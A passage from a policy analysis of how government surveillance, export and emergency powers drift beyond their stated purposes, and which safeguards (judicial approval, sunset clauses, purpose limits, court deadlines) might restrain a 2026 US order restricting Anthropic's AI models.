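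| US plutonium security | Prevent theft | Spying on protesters | Companies, local police | Few rules for private spies | No known theft of a bomb's worth |
| Encryption export controls | Keep strong codes from foreigners | Pressure for police access at home | White House, FBI, NSA | Industry, Congress, lawsuits | Some delay |
| US phone wiretap law | Keep wiretaps working | Extension to broadband | Regulator, openly | Court upheld it | Wiretaps survived; hackers reached them |
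| UK notice to Apple | Access under warrant | None known | Home secretary | Case pending | Unknown |
| UN inspections in Iraq | Disarmament | US spying on Saddam | US agencies | Press reports | Most banned weapons gone |
| Chemical weapons inspections | Disarmament | None known | – | Managed access | 72,000 tonnes destroyed |
| US chemical weapons law | Ban chemical weapons | Charging a jilted wife | Prosecutors | Supreme Court | Little bearing |
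| Patriot Act secret searches | Terrorism and other crime | Mostly drug cases | Congress, judges | Very few refusals | Not measured |
| US phone records | Find terrorists' contacts | Collecting most people's records | President, then secret court | Leak, court, Congress | One new suspect in seven years |
| Section 702 | Watch foreigners abroad | Searches for protesters and donors | FBI staff | Surveillance court, Congress | About 30 new terrorists or plots |
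| British council surveillance | Detect any crime | Dog fouling, school places | Council managers | Tribunal, 2012 limits | Not measured |
| Xinjiang controls | Stop attacks | Mass detention, job vetting | Communist Party | Nothing known | Impossible to check |
| US gun tracing | Trace crime guns | Two breaches, no register | ATF staff | Congress, auditors | 68% of traces found a shop or buyer |
| Henan health codes | Quarantine | Blocking bank protesters | City officials | Public anger, party discipline | Not measured |
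| Singapore tracing app | Trace infections | Murder inquiry | Police, under older law | New law | Not measured |
| Germany's Luca app | Trace infections | Finding witnesses | Police, health office | Press, prosecutors | Not measured |
| Apple and Google tracing | Trace infections | None known | – | Technical design | At least 280,000 infections prevented |
| US chip controls | Limit China's military | A share of sales | President | Nothing yet | Fewer chips, at least until 2025 |
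| China Initiative | Stop spying | Grant-form prosecutions | Justice Department | Trial courts | Some spies convicted |
| Pentagon ban on Anthropic | Prevent sabotage | Punishing a refusal (disputed) | Defense secretary | Courts split | No sabotage shown |
| June 2026 export order | Keep hacking models from foreigners | Pressure on a critic (unproven) | Commerce Department | Department withdrew it | Unclear |
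| Bank reporting | Catch tax evaders and gangs | Terrorism cases; critics abroad | Legislatures, finance ministries | Narrower global standard | Police viewed 5% of US cash reports |

In most of these cases, an executive official decided on the later use without a legislative vote. Several mechanisms make such decisions easy.

### Reuse costs little once a system exists

Suppose a government spends 100 on a database for catching bomb-makers and values the result at 120. Someone then suggests also using it to find benefit cheats, which would be worth 10 and cost another 2 in staff and software. Nobody would have built the database for that, because spending 102 to gain 10 loses 92. But once the database exists, the 100 is already spent, and the new use brings a net gain of 8. Ten such uses would bring a net gain of 80, though no single one would have justified building the database.

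That sum leaves out harm to the people in the database. If the new search does 15 units of harm to innocent people, society loses 7 (10 − 2 − 15). The agency still gains 8, because it does not bear the harm.

The FBI's searches for Americans fit this model well, because for years its software included Section 702 data unless an agent opted out. Sfera, a facial-recognition system that Moscow introduced to speed up metro payments, also fits. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites reports that by 2022 the authorities had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests.

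The AI Now Institute argues that such "function creep" is how algorithmic systems normally work. American gun records count against such a general claim. The ATF has images of records from gun dealers that have closed, and it has not made them searchable, although software could probably do this cheaply.

### Vague words and broad words

Officials stretched the word "relevant" to cover most Americans' phone records, and "manipulate" to cover a supplier that openly refused a contract term. When a word is vague, the official who wants the power often gets to interpret it first. The British case differs because the wording was broad rather than vague. Parliament had let councils investigate "any crime", so it was partly responsible for their dog-fouling patrols.

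Legislators often have good reason to write vague laws, since they cannot foresee every new threat. But the uncertainty burdens firms even when officials take no action. The day after the June order against Anthropic, the Cato Institute (2026) warned that AI companies would have to keep "looking over their shoulder" for other creative uses of old rules.

A formal check can also fail because the records it relies on are vague. American police who search Flock Safety's network of number-plate cameras must record their reasons. Sania and colleagues report that these are often too vague for an auditor to use.

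### Secrecy

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele studied reports on emergency rule that the International Commission of Jurists prepared in the early 1980s. In them, governments in very different countries followed much the same course. At one stage, Scheppele (2022) writes, government becomes "less visible to its citizens just when citizens become more visible" to it.

Secrecy hides misuse from the people who would object to it. The NSA collected phone records in bulk for more than eleven years before Snowden's leak, and Congress banned the practice within two years of the leak. Secrecy can also prevent the target from responding. According to War on the Rocks, Anthropic said the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

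Control powers can also spread without secrecy. Officials have less need to hide them where nobody has the power to object. Drivers in Xinjiang, for example, knew that they had to swipe an ID card to buy petrol.

### The ratchet

The best-known account of why emergency powers last is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs traced the growth of the US government largely to the two world wars and the Great Depression. In each crisis the government took on new powers. Afterwards it gave up many of them, but never enough to return to where it had started. The economics website Econlib describes the same pattern in surveillance after September 2001.

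Crises are clearly not the only cause of government growth. The American income tax amendment, for example, came before the First World War, as a commenter noted in a 2014 discussion on Econlib. Sweden also seems to be a counterexample to Higgs, because its government grew large although the country fought in neither world war. A defender of Higgs replied in the same discussion that the wars were crises for Sweden too, and that its government shrank only partly after 1945.

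Scheppele gives cases that fit Higgs's pattern more closely. In 1962 Colombia's parliament made permanent every emergency decree issued between 1949 and 1958. In 1967 Greek officials reused emergency laws from the late 1940s, although the laws contradicted a newer constitution.

Some control powers have lasted beyond their original purpose, while others have been ended or cut back. The American emergency over export controls has continued for years after the original reason for it ended. But Singapore ended its tracing programme, and the United States dropped most of its limits on encryption. Under Section 702, the FBI's searches for Americans fell by 94 per cent between 2022 and 2025, while Congress added drug trafficking to the grounds for surveillance. Use of a power can therefore fall while its legal scope grows, and the wider scope remains available for the next crisis.

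### Emergency powers after natural disasters

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, looked for a pattern in data from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, with 1,511 observations, each for one country in one year. They chose natural disasters because governments do not cause earthquakes but may provoke riots.

The researchers scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the powers the executive gains in an emergency, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. A separate score measured how easily the executive could declare an emergency. They then compared how many people died, controlling for the number affected and the country's income, population, form of government and region.

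Countries with stronger emergency powers lost more people in disasters of the same size, although they should have lost fewer if those powers save lives. An increase of one standard deviation (0.183) in the powers score is associated with about 16 per cent more deaths. This figure comes from multiplying 0.183 by the main estimate of 0.807, which gives an increase of 0.148 in the logarithm of deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the link. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

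One of their own results weakens that explanation. The link was about the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, although these powers normally become available only after a declaration. Perhaps countries that write strong emergency powers into their constitutions are also worse governed in ways the data don't measure.

The paper's summary says that human rights suffer more where emergencies are easier to declare, but the estimates for both human-rights measures are too imprecise to show this. Freedoms such as speech and movement fared worse under civilian and military autocracies than in parliamentary democracies. Earlier studies of emergency clauses and repression had reached opposite conclusions. The study casts doubt on the assumption that more executive power means a better response, but evidence from floods is a poor guide to handling a stolen weapon.

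Most emergency rule follows the constitution, at least formally. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) identifies 115 of 853 declarations, or 13 per cent, as unlawful. Constitutional provision for emergencies has also become more common. *Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt 2021) reports that about 70 per cent of countries had emergency clauses in their constitutions at the end of the Second World War and about 90 per cent by 2000, and that the permitted grounds for declaring an emergency had multiplied.

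### Chokepoints

In 1973 a group of European and American banks founded SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. They wanted a system faster and safer than telex, and many feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, use SWIFT to show how a network built for efficiency can become a tool of state power. Each new member gains most by joining the system everybody else uses, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A government that can give orders to a hub can watch what passes through it and shut others out of it. Farrell and Newman call these the "panopticon effect" and the "chokepoint effect".

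To have this power, a government needs suitable laws and agencies as well as the right location. With its allies, the United States could monitor SWIFT and cut countries off from it. It could also monitor much of the internet's traffic, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet.

Section 702 is a surveillance power, while the chip controls deny access to technology. Farrell and Newman note that people at home may resist such powers for fear of becoming targets themselves. In June 2026, an export rule aimed at foreigners cut off Anthropic's American customers. Other countries now hold chokepoints too, according to *The Weaponized World Economy* in Foreign Affairs.

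Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) applies the idea to government inside the United States. It describes an administration that controls access to chokepoints in order to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. Trump's AI order of 2 June lets the NSA use a classified test to decide which models the order covers. "Trusted partners" get those models early, but the order doesn't define a trusted partner or specify when everyone else gets access. The article concedes that the order may come to nothing and that earlier presidents used similar methods.

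### When large firms want the controls

Just Security also argues that leading AI companies would join a voluntary scheme because they gain if the government helps choose who gets the best models, which will make it hard for newcomers to get in. On the day of the order, OpenAI published a nine-page plan for governing advanced AI, and one of its executives said it would push for compulsory testing. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of "trusted partner" status.

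A firm that sincerely feared its own technology would also ask for compulsory tests, so OpenAI's motive is unclear from its position. Supporting controls does not guarantee a firm good treatment either. Days before the June order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the government should have the power to stop dangerous models, with guardrails against arbitrary use (Small Wars Journal, 2026). According to ChinaTalk, a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently helped prompt the order. Amazon makes competing models but is also a large investor in Anthropic, so a wish to harm a rival is not the obvious explanation for the call.

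In other cases, big companies fought the controls. Software firms opposed the encryption rules and Nvidia opposed the chip rules because the rules cost them foreign sales. Firms are more likely to ally with officials when a rule burdens their rivals more than it burdens them.

### Whether this is a slippery-slope fallacy

A sceptic can object that the spread of control powers isn't inevitable, because a legislature can allow a database for catching terrorists and refuse one for catching benefit cheats. The law professor Eugene Volokh accepts that this line exists but doubts that its existence settles whether later decision-makers will stop there. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) calls a slope real when one decision makes it materially more likely that other people will later take a further decision.

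His main example is a hypothetical vote on street cameras. In it, 20 per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras whose tapes the police soon erase, and 60 per cent want permanent archives and face recognition. In each pro-camera group, 30 per cent would vote no because of the cost. A proposal for the full system gets 42 per cent (60 × 0.7) and fails, but one for basic cameras gets 56 per cent (80 × 0.7) and passes. A few years later, the cameras are already up, so the objection to the cost has gone and the full system passes with 60 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

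Volokh also describes slippery slopes that begin with poor enforcement. Some people who dislike a ban would still rather see it enforced strictly than see everyone ignore it. A legislator who doubted the chip controls might therefore vote for location checks once smuggling became common.

A slippery slope is unlikely where enough people prefer the middle position. If 30 per cent want no cameras, 40 per cent want basic ones and 30 per cent want the full system, the middle group can vote with the last group to install basic cameras, then with the first to block anything more. A constitutional right can also block the next step. Volokh notes that gun confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but admits that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. The United States has registered machine guns since 1934 without confiscating them, although Congress banned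 new ones for civilians in 1986.

Volokh wrote mainly about voters, legislators and judges. Most of the drift in the table did not need a majority, because an official who already had the data or the power could act alone. This makes drift easier, but also easier to reverse, since a superior or a court can overrule the official.

### Open extensions and the choice of cases

*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines the term as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data system properly does. Because the change must be imperceptible, the phone-records programme was function creep, but Congress's public vote to add drugs to Section 702 was not. An open extension may still be a bad idea, but it is weaker evidence that officials escape control.

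Like the table, academic comparisons depend on which cases become public. Sania and colleagues chose six AI systems partly because enough information about them was publicly available in English. They looked for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later work. One was an Amsterdam system for detecting welfare fraud, which the city dismantled after audits found bias.

Volokh suggests studying cases where a first step did not lead to further ones. The chemical weapons inspections seem to be one such case, which suggests that secrecy and wide rights of entry are not enough to make control powers spread, though the most intrusive of those rights has never been used.

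### Where the cases part

Sania and colleagues found merged databases and weak oversight in both democracies and autocracies, but they compared the systems' features, not the damage the systems did. Police in Mainz misused contact-tracing data to find witnesses, whereas data collected in Xinjiang helped to fill detention camps. Democracies also let secret programmes run for years, but critics there could eventually challenge these programmes through the press, the courts and elections.

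When officials misused controls on materials, they mostly harmed firms and governments. Nvidia lost revenue, and Iraq lost military secrets. Under controls that sort people, some people have lost their jobs or their freedom. Controls on a material can also become controls on people when the material is common or hard to measure. Xinjiang's police could not control knives without identifying cooks, and Ayres expected inexact plutonium accounting to lead to the vetting of workers.

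How a control power spreads depends partly on how many parties it regulates. Officials can bargain with a handful of companies, so in the encryption and chip cases they used their powers as leverage. Officials cannot bargain with millions of phone users but can search their records, so the greater danger there is that the records will be reused for other purposes. A large company can also afford to sue, as Apple and Anthropic did, though it may not if it needs the government's next licence more than a win in court.

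Independent courts helped most when someone argued against the government, as in the prosecutions of Anming Hu and Carol Anne Bond. The judges who approved the phone-records programme were independent too, but they heard only the government's side. In Zhengzhou, the Communist Party's disciplinary body acted faster than any of these courts, but it answered to the same party that ran the health codes.

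## Which safeguards have worked, and what is proposed for AI

Safeguards matter most when officials would rather do without them, but only some of those that governments have tried still work if an agency is dishonest about what it does.

### Approval by a judge

Under prior authorisation, an official must persuade somebody outside the agency, usually a judge, before using a power. Judges rarely refuse. In the year to September 2013, American judges turned down about one in a thousand requests for secret searches. But the refusal rate understates how much this restrains officials, because they tend not to submit requests they expect to lose, and judges can send requests back for changes. In 2025 the surveillance court sent back the first rules for drug surveillance under Section 702.

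But a judge can only apply the test that the law sets. British magistrates' approval probably mattered less than the rule that came with it, which limited councils to more serious offences. Judges also need to hear the other side. Since 2015 the American surveillance court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. If it had done so in 2006, one of them would surely have questioned whether nearly everybody's phone records were "relevant".

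The main drawback of requiring prior approval is delay, which legislators can limit. In an emergency the US attorney general may start a national-security wiretap at once and apply to the surveillance court within seven days.

### Purpose limits and narrow definitions

A purpose limit allows officials to use data or powers only for stated purposes. Germany had one for the Luca contact-tracing app, but police in Mainz still used a guest list to find witnesses. Officials are more likely to obey such limits when they gain nothing by breaking them. John Barton's proposal, for example, would have courts reject evidence of other crimes found in a search for stolen plutonium. The drawback is that some criminals go free, which Singapore's parliament would not accept for murder and six other categories of serious crime.

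A narrow definition limits what a power covers. British councils stopped authorising surveillance of dog owners when the law required a crime with a maximum sentence of at least six months. Anybody can look up a maximum sentence, so managers could not interpret the rule generously, as officials could with "relevant" and "manipulate".

Narrow definitions can miss new dangers, which is why the chemical weapons law covers almost any poison. American drug law instead lets the government control a new drug for two years, with one extra year if needed, while it decides whether to make the control permanent. The government did this in 2018 for a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl. Those controls outlasted the time limit only because Congress voted to extend them several times and then, in 2025, to make them permanent.

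### Sunset clauses

Legislators often renew powers that are due to expire. The Patriot Act set end dates for 16 surveillance provisions, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act days after the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, then renewed and replaced it for about 25 years until it passed a permanent law. Canada's parliament let two terrorism powers lapse in 2007 but restored them in 2013.

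Starting in 1976, American states tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. Thirty-six of them passed laws that would close government agencies on set dates unless the legislature renewed them. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that about a third of these states had repealed or suspended the laws, partly because reviewing the agencies took so much time and money.

Who decides on renewal matters a great deal. Presidents have renewed the emergency over export controls every year since 2001, and Congress can end it only by passing a law that the president may veto. By contrast, renewing Section 215 required a vote in Congress, and opponents used the 2015 deadline to end bulk collection of phone records. Section 702 expired in June 2026 because its supporters could not win a vote.

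Despite that lapse, surveillance could continue for months under orders the court had already approved. Congress could close this gap by making the orders expire with the law, but a useful power might then disappear overnight because of an unrelated dispute.

### Oversight bodies and published figures

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could read classified files and had no programme of its own to defend, so its verdict on the phone records was hard to dismiss. But in January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it too few members to open new investigations. The Government Accountability Office, which found the ATF keeping gun records it should not have had, works for Congress, and the president alone cannot dismiss its head. An overseer that answers to the legislature is therefore better protected from the officials it investigates, although it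 may be less willing to criticise a programme that legislators like.

Overseers also need staff who understand the technology. The US cybersecurity agency is one of three agencies supposed to set up the government's tests of AI models. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

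Publishing rules and figures helps prevent misuse when somebody can act on the figures, but it is not enough by itself. The FBI's searches for information about Americans fell steeply while Congress could see the count and was deciding whether to renew Section 702, though new software settings and approval rules also contributed. American courts publish the number of secret searches every year, yet that number has kept rising.

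The government has not published the rules or the results of its AI tests. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked in August whether a company that made a false safety claim could still be liable for harm after the government had approved its model. The company and its victims cannot know this without published rules.

### Data that nobody holds

An agency cannot misuse data that nobody collected. The Apple and Google tracing system left no list of contacts for the police to demand, and no later law could have created one for earlier months. Managed access at chemical plants likewise keeps unrelated secrets from inspectors. But honest officials also lose useful information, as health offices did with the tracing system.

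This safeguard can conflict with AI safety. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and stop attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The same data could reveal what a journalist or a dissident had asked. Deleting it after 30 days limits that danger only if nobody orders the company to keep it longer. In 2025 an American court made OpenAI preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case.

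Promises by officials are the weakest protection. A minister's promise in Singapore could not bind the police, and the Justice Department can abandon its promise to read the 2024 surveillance law narrowly at any time. An agency's reports on itself are somewhat better, but they failed for years in the case of the phone records. Judges, auditors and deadlines set by a legislature don't depend on the agency's goodwill, but they need accurate information and protection from dismissal or delay.

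### Calls for a public process

On the day of the June order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had an interest in saying so, but others in the industry agreed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association on the "real need for a formal process" instead of one-off licences. Industry representatives also said they were wary of pressing the White House for answers, in case it imposed export controls on them too.

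Londoño opposes a regulator that must approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Yet in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) he argues that the present arrangement may be worse, because a regulator set up by Congress would have powers defined by law and would have to give public reasons, hear criticism and allow appeals. This argument overrates statutes in general, since the 2018 export law exempts officials from most of those duties. In October, Londoño's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) called for clear limits on the government's power to punish AI companies, because that power endangers constitutionally protected expression. Export controls and supply-chain designations are the most obvious powers to limit, as the government used both against Anthropic.

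The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, would let presidents temporarily restrict a model. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it asks for mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. As a hypothetical example of what secrecy allows, it describes officials naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" and giving it the newest models before an election, while refusing them to the Democrats.

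The proposal would apply these limits whichever law the government relied on. This is essential because if Congress passed a careful AI law but left the export powers as they are, an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could avoid it by sending another private letter.

### Powers between inaction and shutdown

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Martijn Rasser, 2026) proposes a permanent agency to review the security of advanced models, with new emergency powers in proportion to the problem. It could first order a company to fix one weakness. If that failed, it could restrict a particular function or group of users, and it would shut a model down only as a last resort. The Commerce Department improvised a similar middle step on 26 June, when it let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again.

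The usual objection is that AI companies would capture the agency, so that it served them instead of the public. Rasser answers that something like capture had already happened. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took his researchers' findings to the Treasury secretary, and within about a day the government had restricted a competitor's products. It is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the findings. An agency with its own laboratory could have tested them, but large companies would have years to court its staff and shape its rules.

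Rasser also wants the agency to have enough money for the work and safeguards against political pressure. He says the government's technical case against Anthropic may have been sound, but that even good evidence should go through a proper process.

### Court deadlines for licences

A licensing system can silence someone by taking too long to decide, even if it never refuses permission. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Ben Vagle argues that any system for licensing the release of model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

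The leading case on such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without doing so, and a court convicted him, although the state admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Maryland's law set no deadline for a court to rule, and an earlier exhibitor had waited six months to win an appeal. The Court laid down three rules:

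1. The censor has to go to court to stop a film, and has to prove that the law does not protect it.
2. Before a court rules, the censor may hold the film back only for a short, fixed period.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

A law could give an agency 14 days to license a model's weights or ask a judge to block them, and give the judge another 14 days to decide. The developer would have an answer within 28 days, and the agency could not block a release by failing to act. However, a short-staffed agency might miss its deadline and let a dangerous model out by mistake, and nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. The law could let the judge grant a single extension if the agency produced evidence of serious harm.

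The federal appeals judges who ruled for Daniel Bernstein in 1999 applied these rules to encryption code. Commentators disagree about whether they apply to weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a ban on sharing dangerous weights concerns what the weights do, not what they express. Another Lawfare article describes language models as models of expressive activity, with a strong claim to protection as "pure speech". The Supreme Court has said that permits unrelated to what a speaker says, such as those for events in a park, don't need the full *Freedman* procedure. Congress could avoid the dispute by writing the deadlines into the law.

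### Private inspectors

Ball, who objects to inspection devices on chips, would also keep the government at a distance from the companies it regulates. Under his 2025 plan, a public commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and to audit, once a year, the AI developers that chose to join. Customers might still misuse the models of a developer that passed, but it could not be sued for the resulting harm unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body ignored violations, the commission could withdraw its licence.

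Competition between the bodies is meant to keep costs down and allow different methods. It also makes political pressure harder to apply, since a company that distrusts one body can go to another. Ball's proposal, described in a passage quoted in *Liability for misuse of models*, would give the commission no general power to make rules. But if the commission withdrew a body's licence, every company that body had certified would lose its legal protection at once. A hostile president with influence over the commission could therefore put pressure on all of a body's clients by threatening that body.

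The plan also relies on inspectors that depend on the companies for business. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) questions whether such bodies would be independent. Credit-rating agencies, for example, are paid by bond issuers, and they gave high ratings to mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008. Ball answers that the public commission would audit the inspectors, so his plan would still need a capable government agency.

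In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht likes the plan for AI that companies develop in an open market but sees limits to it once governments treat AI as a security matter. The events of June 2026 support this view, since protection from customers' lawsuits would not have helped Anthropic against the Commerce Department.

### Does a statute restrain officials better?

Anthropic's disputes with the government allow a rough comparison of three laws, since they involved the same company in the same year. The procurement law of 2010 and the rules under it set specific requirements, and Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had not met them. The 2018 supply-chain law is worded more broadly, and the Pentagon won the case under it. The 2018 export law leaves judges little to review, and no court ruled on the June order before the department withdrew it. The government had the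 most trouble with the law that set the most specific requirements, though different judges heard the two Pentagon cases, which may explain part of the difference.

The phone records programme supports the same conclusion. Between 2001 and 2006 it had no statutory basis, so outsiders had no legal text to check it against. After 2006 officials distorted the meaning of Section 215 to justify the programme, but an appeals court later used the section's wording to rule against them.

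In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman expects that without an AI law the government will keep resorting to "ad hoc legal contortions". To end them, a new law would need technical standards, which may not exist yet. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball writes that nobody, including the administration, seems to know what a company must do before it can release a model as capable as Mythos. If Congress legislated now, it might have to write "unreasonable risk" into the law and leave officials to decide what that means.

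Critics on the right make a more basic objection. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a later administration will use a well-intentioned regulatory chokepoint as a political tool. It would prefer companies to voluntarily show new models to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a few weeks before release. Anthropic says it spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others before launch, but the government still restricted the model three days after its release.

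The objection is stronger against laws that create large permanent systems. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) says the bill envisions comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing. A later government could turn the staff, records and powers created by such a law to other purposes, as Serbia and Turkey did with rules on terrorist financing.

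Since 1934 a federal law has required American broadcasting stations to hold licences, and it forbids the regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), from censoring them. In November 2026 the FCC was reviewing the licences of ABC, a television network. According to Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026), Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review because it probably violated the First Amendment, and wrote that the commission "may not retaliate against or punish" broadcasters for disfavoured speech. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *ABC v. FCC* describes the ruling as a preliminary injunction, so the case is not over.

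Both sides can use this example. The licensing system gave officials leverage over ABC that they would not have had over a newspaper, and the ban on censorship did not deter them. But ABC could quickly get a court order against them. An AI law would probably work similarly, so it should create as few standing powers as possible and give companies a fast route to a judge.

A worse government could inherit dangerous powers even if no new law is passed, because the 2018 export law has no end date. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of AI could get officials used to invoking emergency powers before any emergency exists. A new law would reduce the danger only if it also narrowed the powers in existing laws.

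Congress may not act soon. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill must survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Meanwhile, the White House and leading AI companies have agreed on a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it in many ways but thinks it leaves questions open. A voluntary commitment does not legally limit what the government may do to a company.

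### The June order with safeguards in place

Each safeguard would have changed the 18 days between Lutnick's letter and the end of the controls in a different way:

- Prior authorisation, with the seven-day exception for emergencies, would have put the case before a judge by 19 June. Under the *Freedman* rules the department would also have had to prove its case, whereas Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence.
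- A purpose limit would have required a stated purpose, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. If the concern was hacking, as Anthropic understood, the limit would have changed little at first. It would have mattered if officials had used the later talks to discuss the Pentagon contract, since Anthropic could have asked a court to lift the order.
- A definition limited to foreign military intelligence services would have left Anthropic's Canadian engineers at work. It would also have missed a criminal gang in a friendly country.
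- A 14-day sunset clause would have ended the order on 26 June unless the department renewed it. The department could still have kept Fable 5 off, but only by making a fresh decision.
- An independent laboratory could have tried the reported method on other companies' models. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same level of ability, and AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* says that weaker models on sale since October 2025 had the same vulnerability. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argued the day after the order that like cases should be treated alike, which would have meant letters to other companies too.
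- A duty to publish reasons would have told customers why they had lost the models. AEI noted that weeks later there was still no official notice of what had triggered the order or why it ended. The notice could have left out how the bypass worked.

Anthropic had not collected data on its users' nationality and could not check it in real time, so it cut everyone off. If it had held a passport record for each user, Americans could have kept their access, and the order would have done less damage. But the company would then have had a nationality register of its users, who by its own account numbered in the hundreds of millions, and another official could have sent a letter demanding it.
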